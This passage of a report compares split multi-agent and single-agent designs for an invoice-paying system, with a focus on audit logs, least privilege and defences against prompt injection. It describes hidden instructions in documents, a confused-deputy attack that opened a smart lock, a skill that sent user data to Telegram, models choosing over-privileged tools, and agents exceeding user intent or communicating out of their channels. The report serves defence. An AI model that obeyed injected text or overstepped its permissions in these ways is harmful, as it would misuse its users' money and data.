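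But splitting a system also creates some of the auditor's work. Surapani and colleagues observe that each change in a conventional application can be traced to one login. In a multi-agent system, the auditor may have to match records from several components with different formats and clocks, and a component may have summarised the original instruction before passing it on. Surapani and colleagues consider most delegation mechanisms less urgent for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, because the chain of delegation is short. Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the orchestration responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent. At the invoice company, that is whoever maintains the script.

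Subagents are even harder to identify, because an orchestrator may create one for a single search and discard it seconds later. A permanent account for each would be impractical, so Bengio and colleagues point to credentials that expire with the subagent. A name like "search subagent 4,812" won't help an auditor six months later unless the log also records which orchestrator created the subagent, for which task and with what permissions.

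An experiment is needed to show whether auditors do better overall with a split system. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and rated mechanisms, but they didn't test auditors. Researchers could plant unauthorised payments in a set of invoices and give each auditor either a single agent's log of the set or a split system's. They could then measure how many of the planted payments the auditors found, how long they took and how often they blamed the wrong person. The earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues of a single agent with two agent teams doesn't settle the question, because it measured failure attribution and auditors also have to establish on whose authority an action was taken.

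### Legal duties and official guidance

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, once the Act's duties for those systems apply. Article 19 will also require providers to keep the logs. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. According to Surapani and colleagues, the relevant fields include employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services, with exemptions for narrow procedural tasks that don't materially influence a decision. A system that pays suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside these fields, but the same three-component design would probably be covered if the company adapted it to read, score and reject job applications.

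The Act prescribes the outcome without specifying an architecture, so a provider could comply with a single agent whose actions are well logged. Bengio and colleagues claim that regulators and standards bodies in several jurisdictions are converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The passages they quote from the EU, China and the OECD support the demand for logs, but none mentions tampering.

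The US material is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a person's authorisation. Their draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which NIST published in February, sets no requirements. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) plans to produce a practice guide with worked implementations. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), offers a summary of the comments received and still invites more.

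### What the log can't show

Valid signatures on every token and log entry would show which keys the components used, but they wouldn't prove that Maya wanted this supplier to receive £4,100. Surapani and colleagues regard proving this as an open problem, because a model uses its judgement to turn her instruction into a payment, and they doubt that more cryptography would help. One remedy they suggest is to ask a person to approve each consequential action.

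However, an approval does not always show that someone reviewed the request. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests begin to click "allow" by reflex. If Maya approved sixty payments in four minutes, the log would contain sixty valid approvals, but there would be good reason to doubt that she had read any of the requests. The company should therefore record the click, what the approval screen displayed and how long it was open.

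The log is least reliable on why a component acted as it did. The matcher wrote that the extra £2,700 was probably freight. This belief may have led it to draft the entry, or the remark may have been plausible but had little bearing on the result. Cemri and colleagues found that agents sometimes act against their own written reasoning, so an auditor can use stored reasoning as a lead but shouldn't rely on it to establish why a component acted.

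Some designers have the agent write a complete plan before it reads any outside material. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls such a plan a clear, auditable record of the agent's intent, but offers no measurements to support this. An auditor can compare the plan with the tool calls, and a payment that appears in the log but not in the plan deserves attention. A plan wouldn't have helped much in the disputed run, because the planned steps would have been to read the invoice, compare it with the order, draft the entry and pay, and the log shows that the components did those things in that order.

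## Giving each component only the permissions it needs

A log can help the company work out what went wrong after a bad payment, but narrow permissions can prevent the payment, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary mistake. Attacks are harder to guard against because an attacker will look for the most damaging thing a component can do.

### What an injected instruction can reach

Suppose somebody emails the company a PDF containing a hidden instruction. If the single general agent opens the PDF and follows the instruction, the attacker can use any of the agent's five tools, including the one that releases payments, even though the agent needed only a document viewer to read the file. A single agent has the combined permissions of all its tools, so anyone who can put an instruction in a document it reads may be able to use all of those permissions.

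In the split system, only the reader opens the PDF, and the reader can't pay anyone. But the reader's output goes to the matcher, and the matcher's output goes to the payer, so the attacker may be able to use them too. Let A(c) be the authority of component c. An instruction that takes control of the reader can reach

A(reader) ∪ D(matcher) ∪ D(payer),

where D(matcher) is the part of the matcher's authority that some message from the reader could set in motion, and D(payer) is the part of the payer's authority that the matcher's output could then set in motion. For the single agent, the corresponding set is

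A(reader) ∪ A(matcher) ∪ A(payer).

Splitting therefore helps only to the extent that D(matcher) and D(payer) are smaller than A(matcher) and A(payer). If the matcher does whatever the reader asks, and the payer does whatever the matcher asks, then D equals A for both components and the split gives no protection against this attack.

There is some evidence that dividing up the tools may not be enough to stop attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, which plants malicious instructions in the material that agents read. The researchers divided the tools for each kind of task among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. With no other defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 cases when GPT-4.1 ran the agents and in 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The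 newer GPT-5.5 resisted them all, although the researchers caution that stronger attacks might still work on it. They compared the divided system with an undivided one only on ordinary tasks without attacks, so the figures don't show how much the division helped.

### A precedent in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, had a similar problem. Its server needs the highest privileges on the machine because it checks passwords and starts sessions for any user. It also processes data from strangers who haven't logged in yet. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described how to divide the server. A process with almost no privileges handles the network traffic, and a small privileged process called the monitor waits for requests from it.

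The monitor accepts only a short list of requests, such as checking a password, and only at the right stage of a login. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process can therefore ask the monitor to check a password but not to run a command as the administrator. In the notation above, the monitor's authority is very large, but a stranger can trigger only a small part of it. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues observe in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) that this protection depends on a well-crafted interface between the processes.

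The monitor is ordinary code, so unless it has a bug it refuses every forbidden request, whereas a model in its place would refuse only most of them. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that denies 99% of unauthorised requests, and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

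### What the reader may pass on

The company can apply the same idea by fixing the form of the reader's output. Suppose the reader may pass on only a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number and an amount, and ordinary code discards everything else. The payer takes the bank account from the company's supplier register, which none of the components can change. An attacker who controls the reader would then get these results:

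| Attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Send money to a new bank account | Fails, because the record has no field for bank details |
| Overpay a supplier | Succeeds unless the matcher checks the amount against the order |
| Pay for an order twice | Succeeds unless the ledger shows that the company has already paid |
| Make the company overlook a genuine invoice | Succeeds, because the reader can leave it out |

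Overpayment matters because the attacker may be the supplier. The matcher let an overpayment through in the £4,100 case, so code should compare each payment with its order and hold any that differs. With that check and a record of past payments, the worst a hijacked reader can do is delay an invoice or get a real order paid to its real supplier before the goods arrive.

These limits add delays and manual work. A supplier that really does change banks has to wait for an employee to confirm the new details and update the register. A legitimate freight charge also needs a person's attention.

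The fields must also be too small to carry an instruction. With 2,000 suppliers and amounts up to £5,000, counted in pence, the supplier number and the amount together can take 2,000 × 500,000 values, or one billion. That is about 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. *L3M* (2026) describes a stricter design for agents that sort bug reports. A separate subagent reads the report and answers with one of three fixed words, so the report has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent that acts, as long as timing and failures carry no extra information.

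The invoice number is harder, because the supplier chooses it and it may contain letters. A 60-character limit would leave room for a short sentence. The company could instead keep the number out of the other components' contexts and give them a reference to it, which ordinary code would replace with the real number in the ledger. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses such references for all untrusted data and requires the user's approval before the raw text enters the privileged agent's context.

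### What typed messages cost

Programmers call the permitted form of a field its type, so a record like the invoice company's is a typed message. Jacob and colleagues tested typed messages in three systems. In each, a quarantined agent read the untrusted material and could pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to a privileged agent, which used them to decide what to do.

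The shopping agent received 500 purchase instructions, and one review of the product it should have bought contained hostile text. The calendar agent arranged meetings for 100 pairs of simulated people, some of whom tried to extract the user's private appointments. The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real software faults, and the attack was meant to make it add an unrelated file.

| Agent | Ordinary success, free text | Ordinary success, typed | Attack success, free text | Attack success, typed |
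|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with typed messages, even though it had several extra steps to help it. Scheduling a meeting takes little more than a list of possible times, but a bug report may contain an explanation that can't be reduced to a category and some line numbers. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains that any restricted message has to compress what the quarantined agent saw, which may remove something the privileged agent needs. Invoices are probably closer to meetings, although a supplier's remark that it has delivered half the order would need its own field.

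Typed messages can still carry misleading values, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get the quarantined agent to send them. Their shopping agent has some protection because it reduces each review to two scores from 0 to 10 and uses the median scores for the product. An attacker may control the scores from one review, but one review among fifty will hardly move the median. An invoice has only one amount, so the company has to check that amount against the order.

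### How free text undoes the protection

Suppose a developer adds a "notes" field to the record so that the reader can mention partial deliveries. The matcher now receives sentences that the attacker may have influenced, and it normally acts on messages from the reader. The reader still has only two tools, but D(matcher) may now cover everything the matcher is authorised to do.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents arranged in a hierarchy. Each agent may be secure by itself, meaning that text from its tools can't add new actions to its plan. The system as a whole is still insecure for some tasks if some tool returns untrusted text and agents are free to build their messages out of tool results. The untrusted text can end up in a message to another agent, which treats the message as an instruction from its user.

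Their remedy is to split each message into two parts. One contains instructions, and software refuses to send it if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other contains data. The receiving agent can pass this data to its tools, but the model that writes the agent's plan never receives it. The notes about part deliveries could then be sent as data for an employee to read.

The same weakness returns if a component can fetch the untrusted material for itself. If the matcher had an email tool, for instance, it could look up suppliers' corrections, but it would then read the attacker's text directly, without the protection of the reader's narrow record.

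### Separating proposal from approval

The matcher proposes a payment and the payer approves it, an arrangement accountants call separation of duties. Neither can complete a payment alone, so an attacker has to mislead both. Saltzer and Schroeder included a similar principle in their 1975 paper, with the example of a lock that needs two keys.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent design that splits permissions between a planner and a worker. The planner reads untrusted documents and may propose actions but can't carry them out. The worker carries out authorised actions but reads only labelled summaries or extracted fields, never the original documents.

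The benefit depends on whether the approver can catch the proposer's mistakes. Suppose the matcher lets through 10% of the wrong amounts it receives. If the payer also misses 10% of wrong amounts, and its mistakes are independent of the matcher's, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, will get past both. But a payer that only checks that the payment equals the ledger entry will catch none of the matcher's mistakes, so 10% will still get through. If the payer runs the same model as the matcher and reads the same note about freight, it might miss 80% of what the matcher missed, and 8% would get through.

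The payer therefore needs evidence that the matcher didn't write. The company could give the payer one more permission, to look up the purchase order directly. This is a reasonable exception to keeping its permissions to a minimum, because reading an order can do little harm and the payer's own code can make the comparison.

Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that a person approve payments. The invoice company might require this only when the amount differs from the order or the supplier is new. Separation of duties requires a separate approver, which doesn't have to be another agent, so a person or a piece of code could approve a single agent's payments.

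### Three designs and their tests

Researchers have built several systems that enforce limits like these in software. CaMeL controls where an agent's plan comes from, AgentSandbox controls what information an agent holds, and SEAgent controls which actions may follow from which sources.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It splits one agent into two models with an interpreter between them, and would handle an invoice roughly as follows:

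1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: open the invoice, extract the amount, look up the order, draft the entry, pay.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable, which the privileged model doesn't read.
3. To extract the amount, the program calls a quarantined model that has no tools. This model reads the invoice and returns a value.
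4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the company's policies, such as a ban on sending private data to people who aren't allowed to see it.

A hidden instruction in the invoice may corrupt the amount, but it can't add a second payment, because the program was complete before any component opened the invoice.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which separates agents by how long they last. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term information and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts an ephemeral agent, which the system discards afterwards. A filter decides which personal details the ephemeral agent receives, a firewall checks everything the agent exchanges with outside services, and another filter checks the agent's answer. If an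 ephemeral agent were hijacked, it would know little beyond the current task, and the hijacking would end when the system discarded the agent.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that agents can't waive the operator's rules. People and a language model label each tool, for instance by whether outsiders could have written its output and how much harm its actions could do. During a run, SEAgent records every flow of information between tools and agents as an arrow in a graph. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that changes something if the path to it began with unverified outside information.

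The attack results in this table all come from AgentDojo or the divided version of it:

| Design | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% | 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, on separate industrial tasks |
| CaMeL with two-part messages | 12.9% | 0.0% | 24.8 points lower, on the same industrial tasks |
| AgentSandbox | 44.4% | 4.3% | 83.8% down to 82.0% |
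| SEAgent | 39.1% | 0.0% | From 8 points lower to 4 points higher, on other tasks |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the researchers used different models and the attacks weren't all the same.

The CaMeL rows are averages over five models, which Peters-Gill and colleagues ran without any of CaMeL's optional policies. With CaMeL in each agent, every attack that still succeeded had crossed from one agent to another in free text, and two-part messages stopped all of these attacks. Most of the lost usefulness came from having to write the program in advance, because the agent couldn't add a step if a search returned something unexpected. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It was 13.4 points for CaMeL in each agent and less than one point more for two-part messages.

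Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this test of it, so reruns by other groups are useful. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rerun used adapted code, which may explain some of the failures. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL worked reasonably well, because its privileged model has to write code for results it hasn't seen. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL's extra stages make it considerably slower.

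It is also unclear how much of CaMeL's security comes from having two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with its policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system became far less useful. CaMeL is particularly weak against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that attacks using false data succeeded in 49.1% of cases with no defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models and 23.1% when its policies were added.

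This weakness matters a great deal for the invoice system, whose whole job is to make payments based on documents. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two attacks that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation involved a payment whose details were supposed to come from a document, and CaMeL's developers consider such cases outside its scope. CaMeL could stop an invoice from triggering an extra payment, but the company would still need its own check on the amount.

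AgentSandbox has the smallest measured loss of usefulness, but Zhang, Su and colleagues tested it mainly with GPT-4o against one style of attack, and call the evaluation preliminary. The table here uses an undefended attack rate of 44.35%, the average of the attack rates in their results. Their text gives 58.84%, but that is the average share of tasks completed under attack. They also tested a single agent that removed unneeded tools before each task. This reduced successful attacks to 8.9%, so much of the improvement did not require separate agents, although this agent completed only 71.2% of ordinary tasks.

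SEAgent's rule about outside information would block every payment the invoice company makes, because every payment begins with an email from outside. The only two false alarms in SEAgent's own tests arose for the same reason, when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The company could have SEAgent ask a person each time, or write an exception for amounts that code has checked against an order. Either would work, but security would then depend on the person or the check.

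Ji and colleagues stopped every attack on one benchmark but measured usefulness on another. They also switched off the rules when they measured usefulness with several agents, so the rules' effect there is unknown. SEAgent allows any action that no rule mentions, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse anything not expressly permitted.

### Confused deputies, shared credentials and powerful orchestrators

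A component that lacks a permission can sometimes get another component that has it to act on its behalf. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Ji and colleagues give the example of an Android app that isn't allowed to access the phone's location but gets it through the system's settings app. They reproduced the problem with household agents. A search agent had no tool for opening the front door, but it asked the agent that controlled the smart lock to open it, and that agent did.

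The lock agent was allowed to open the door, so a check on its own permissions would have found nothing wrong. The system must also check who made the request. If the invoice company's reader tells the payer that Maya has approved an urgent payment, the payer should refuse, however convincing the message is, because the reader has no authority to order payments. Tokens whose permissions narrow at each handoff can carry the requester's identity with the request. SEAgent can trace the request back to an untrusted agent, and it blocked the attack on the lock, but Ji and colleagues tested this only as a case study.

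Shared credentials, such as the single service account described earlier, give the reader the same permissions as the payer. The company can test for this by using the reader's credential to try to release a payment in a copy of the system that isn't connected to the bank. If the payment goes through, only the reader's software limits what it can do.

An orchestrator can also recombine the permissions that the designers divided. Ji and colleagues tested this with IsolateGPT, an earlier design in which a central model plans the work and isolated models each handle one tool. They planted malicious text in a database that the system consulted. When the text reached only the isolated models, 3% to 6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the kind of harm, compared with 43% to 55% when it reached the central model. Attacks through the central model that aimed at financial harm succeeded 51% of the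 time, about as often as against an agent with no defence.

Del Rosario and colleagues suggest that a planner may need no tools, and that the component that carries out a plan should hold only the tool for the current step. Removing the planner's tools limits what it can do directly, but it can still ask every other component to act, so if it follows a malicious instruction, the whole system may be affected. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner is safer. The invoice company can do this easily because its orchestrator is a script that runs the same steps every time. A research orchestrator, however, has to read what its subagents found on the web to decide what to search for next, and a typed message would leave out most of what it needs.

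All of this assumes that components can communicate only through the channels their designers provided. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. The invoice company should therefore look for anything its components share, such as a folder, database or log they can all write to. It should either remove each one or apply the same limits to it as to the components' messages.

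## Limiting a single agent's permissions task by task

The invoice company could also limit its agent's permissions task by task, without splitting the agent. The agent would have no access to payments when Maya asks which invoices are overdue, but would get access for a few minutes when she asks it to pay them.

### How a task gets its permissions

The decision has to come from outside the model, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction would also follow it when choosing its own permissions. For Maya's 9:10 request to pay the day's invoices, a trusted permission service could work like this:

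1. The agent starts with a credential that proves only which program it is. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping this credential separate from the authority to act, so that it doesn't become a master key.
2. The service reads Maya's request before the agent opens any email, and lists what the task needs: the invoice mailbox, purchase orders, draft ledger entries, and payments of up to £5,000 that match their orders.
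3. When the agent reaches a step, the service issues a credential for that operation, which expires within a minute or so.
4. A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each call with the list and refuses anything else.
5. When the run ends, the service cancels any credentials that haven't expired yet.

The second step is the hardest. An employee can write the list once for a routine job like this one, but when requests vary, software has to derive the list from ordinary language, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes with a system called PAuth. Critics could object that ordinary language is too vague for this. *Beyond OAuth* argues that vagueness is a separate problem, since OAuth today grants overly broad permissions even when the task is perfectly clear.

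The position of the gateway also matters. A check close to the model can take the whole task into account, but an agent may find a route around it. A check inside the payment system is hard to avoid but may have no information about Maya's request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

### Five levels of permission

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a system can apply least privilege. In the invoice system, they could look like this:

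| Level | Example of a limit | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | For a list of overdue invoices, the agent sees no payment tool | Misuse of a tool the task does need |
| Timing of calls | The payment tool works only once the invoice has a ledger entry | A wrong amount in the entry |
| Arguments | The amount must equal the order, and the money must go to the registered account | Payment before the goods arrive |
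| Returned data | An order query returns one supplier's prices and no others | Misuse of the prices it returns |
| Delegation | A subagent looking for a missing invoice can search one mailbox but can't draft or pay | A misleading answer from the subagent |

The £4,100 payment would have passed every check in the table except the one on arguments. The task needed the payment tool, and the ledger entry existed.

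For visible tools, *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) gives an exact rule. Agent a sees tool t only if

ReqScopes(t) ⊆ Scopes(a) and PolicyAllows(a, t),

so the agent must hold every permission the tool requires, and the company's policy must also allow the call. The gateway still has to refuse calls to hidden tools, because a model may guess a tool's name.

Reviewing each agent's permissions separately could miss two problems that Parisel (2026) describes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*. First, even when delegation is one-way, a subagent can influence the agent that delegated to it, since its answer may contain text from a malicious email. Second, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access.

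### Predicting what a task needs

The approach depends on whether software can accurately predict which permissions a task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this in September on 600 office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company.

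The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks. The permission must be on a fixed list for the user's department. A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, must also predict it from the task's description. Finally, it must not break a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules exempt departments whose normal work needs the combination.

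Noyan weighted the riskiest permissions at 3 points, the middle group at 2 and the safest at 1, for a total of 31 points. He measured how much of that total each version removed on the 100 tasks left out of training, compared with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions.

| What limits the agent | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks missing something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department list | 27.9% | 2% |
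| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department list and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier removed 78% of what the department list had left in place, and it did so without separate agents, which supports the objection to splitting. Even a perfect system could have removed at most about 86% without withholding something a task needed, because the classifier correctly granted about 4.4 of the 31 points per task.

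The second column is less encouraging. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 90%, meaning that about nine in ten of its grants are correct. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission at its standard setting, but it gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need.

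The rules added nothing when applied after the classifier. When Noyan removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, the rules cut the permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, so he suggests applying the rules during a run, when an agent tries to use the second permission.

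All the tasks were legitimate and no agent carried them out, so the 84.4% measures permissions removed, not how many attacks would fail. The classifier would also grant too many permissions if an attacker could alter the task description. Maya types her own task descriptions, but a system that turned incoming emails into tasks would let suppliers influence the agent's permissions.

### Permissions that arrive with a skill

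Many agents now get new abilities from skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions, often with scripts. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records periods of concentrated work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill needs to read some local records. But it also instructs the agent to send the report, details of the computer and its command history to somebody on Telegram.

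SkillScope maps the actions in a skill, generates tasks that would trigger the suspicious ones, and runs each task with and without the suspicious action. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. It found over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. A manual check confirmed about 94% of a sample of these findings. The definition covers careless design as well as malice, so the 10% isn't an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

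Over-privileged actions occurred in 7,033 of the 16,743 tasks that SkillScope generated. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because SkillScope generated the tasks from the skills' own structure to test suspicious actions.

The same action can be appropriate for one request and excessive for another, so deleting it may break the skill. SkillScope instead adds a condition that must be met before the action runs. This reduced over-privileged actions in its tests by 88.56%, and legitimate tasks still worked. But many of the conditions are only sentences in the skill's instruction file, so a company would still want a gateway that blocks calls that violate them.

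### When the agent asks for more

If 23% of tasks lack a permission, 1,000 tasks a day would produce about 230 failures or requests for more access. People have to answer those requests, and there is good evidence that they do it badly. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a report that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts.

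The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, which gives no sample size or dates for it. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, the same reflexive clicking that NIST warns about. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are clicking reflexively, since most commands from a coding agent are safe to approve.

A later experiment is better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in which one prompt had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that wouldn't explain why they refused less often as the session went on.

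Anthropic used these results to argue for auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It missed 17% of an earlier set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Subagents make reviewing harder, because inside a subagent's context the orchestrator's instruction looks like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore added a check at each delegation, which a single agent wouldn't need.

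According to the same report, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those plans were probably just bad, but the invoice company might still get more careful answers by showing Maya the whole list of permissions once, before the run, than by interrupting her for each payment.

### Charging the agent for extra permissions

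Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, a scheme meant to reduce such requests. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can obtain more for a short period, within a limit set by its owner. Doing so uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The extra permissions end when their period expires, the agent returns them, or the budget runs out.

The cost per minute is

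s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term for each extra permission held. The weight w reflects the permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. In the main example, an agent may never combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send or change something outside. With one of these present, s is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

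Suppose a coding agent has read public bug reports, which are untrusted input. It is charged 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute for permission to read the code of a public project. Write access adds a way to change something outside, so the charge for reading and writing together is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for six minutes, then has both permissions for six more, the total is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. If it asks for both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes, the total is 240. The agent sees these charges before it chooses, and the more cautious plan has the lower total.

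The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long, whatever the model does. It limits harm less, because an agent can copy a private file in seconds. The scheme is still a proposal, and the numbers in the example come from a simulation with illustrative parameters.

A price affects the agent's choices only if the model responds to it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), which introduced the ToolPrivBench test set. It found that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, across 544 scenarios where a weaker tool would have been enough. Models chose powerful tools more often after a temporary failure, and instructions in the prompt gave only limited help in such cases.

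Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran all 544 scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). Showing each tool's privilege and cost reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant information in the same format didn't help. On most models, though, the agent mainly tried the weaker tools first and then turned to the powerful one anyway.

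Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the other 48.9%, the agent either used a risky tool or didn't finish, so prices and instructions can't replace a gateway. None of the conditions tested an enforced budget.

### What stays in the context

Suppose the company also lets its agent write to suppliers. The agent looks up an order from supplier A that includes a confidential discount, and the permission service then cancels its access to orders. The agent is next given permission to email supplier B about a missing invoice number. It can no longer look up A's discount, but the discount is still in its context and could end up in the email. The email would pass the gateway's checks because both the tool and the recipient are permitted. The gateway could also search the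 email for the exact figure, but it would probably miss a remark that other firms offer roughly a third off.

Hidden instructions persist in the same way. Let Aₜ be the agent's authority at step t, and let n be the last step before the system discards the context. An instruction that the agent reads at step t can reach

Aₜ ∪ Aₜ₊₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ.

The invoice agent reads the email first and pays last, so locking the payment tool until the end only delays an attack. Checking the payment amount and account does help. With the same checks as in the split system, a hijacked single agent can do little more with the payment tool than a hijacked reader could.

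Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may combine facts from them to work out relationships that no single source reveals. Each lookup can be legitimate even though the user never meant to disclose what the assistant concludes.

Software can respond by tracking where data came from. But once a model has read two documents, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a sentence it writes, so a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes as if it came from everything in its context. Elastic least privilege does this with labels that remain after a permission ends. An agent that has read untrusted and sensitive material keeps both labels until the system discards its context, along with any memory or cache.

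Once the invoice agent had read an email and an order, these labels would block every payment, much as SEAgent's rule about outside information would. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that this limit blocks some legitimate work, and suggest either having the owner approve an exception or passing cleaned-up data to a separate session. Restarting the agent isn't enough if the new session opens the same emails.

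The company would therefore again have one context that reads the email and another that receives a short record and makes the payment. This splits the work by context, even if the same program and model run both halves, and it brings back the risk of losing information in the handoff. CaMeL tracks data more precisely, but it also relies on a second context.

### Which protections need a second context

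An external check is enough when code can determine from the call itself or the company's records whether to allow the action. A second context is needed when the danger comes from what the model has already read and the task still has to continue.

| Protection | External check enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't use tools its task doesn't need | Yes | The service withholds the credentials |
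| Access ends with the task | Yes | The service cancels the credentials |
| Payments match their orders and go to registered accounts | Yes | Code can compare the values |
| Confidential data stays out of later messages | Only by blocking the messages | Code can't reliably recognise a paraphrase |
| Hidden instructions don't shape later messages | Only by blocking the messages | The instructions remain in the context |
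| Facts from different sources stay apart | Only by blocking one of the sources | The model can combine whatever it has read |

The invoice company can keep a single agent for payments if code checks every payment. If the agent also emails suppliers, it should write each email in a fresh context that contains only that supplier's records, with any text from the supplier treated as untrusted. This doesn't require a separate model or codebase.

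## Replacing one component without rebuilding the rest

Separate models and code help when the company wants to change one component and leave the rest alone. Suppose a new model reads scanned invoices better than the reader component's current model. The company would want to switch the reader to the new model without changing the matcher or the payer.

Occasions to reconsider which model to use come up often. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of models' capabilities. By its 2026 count, the top-ranked model changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The count includes increases within the margin of error, so there were fewer than 17 clear improvements. The top-ranked model may also be no better than a cheaper one at a task such as reading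 invoices. Even so, a company that reconsidered its model at every change would have done so about seven times a year.

### How a replacement works

For the reader, a careful replacement could go like this:

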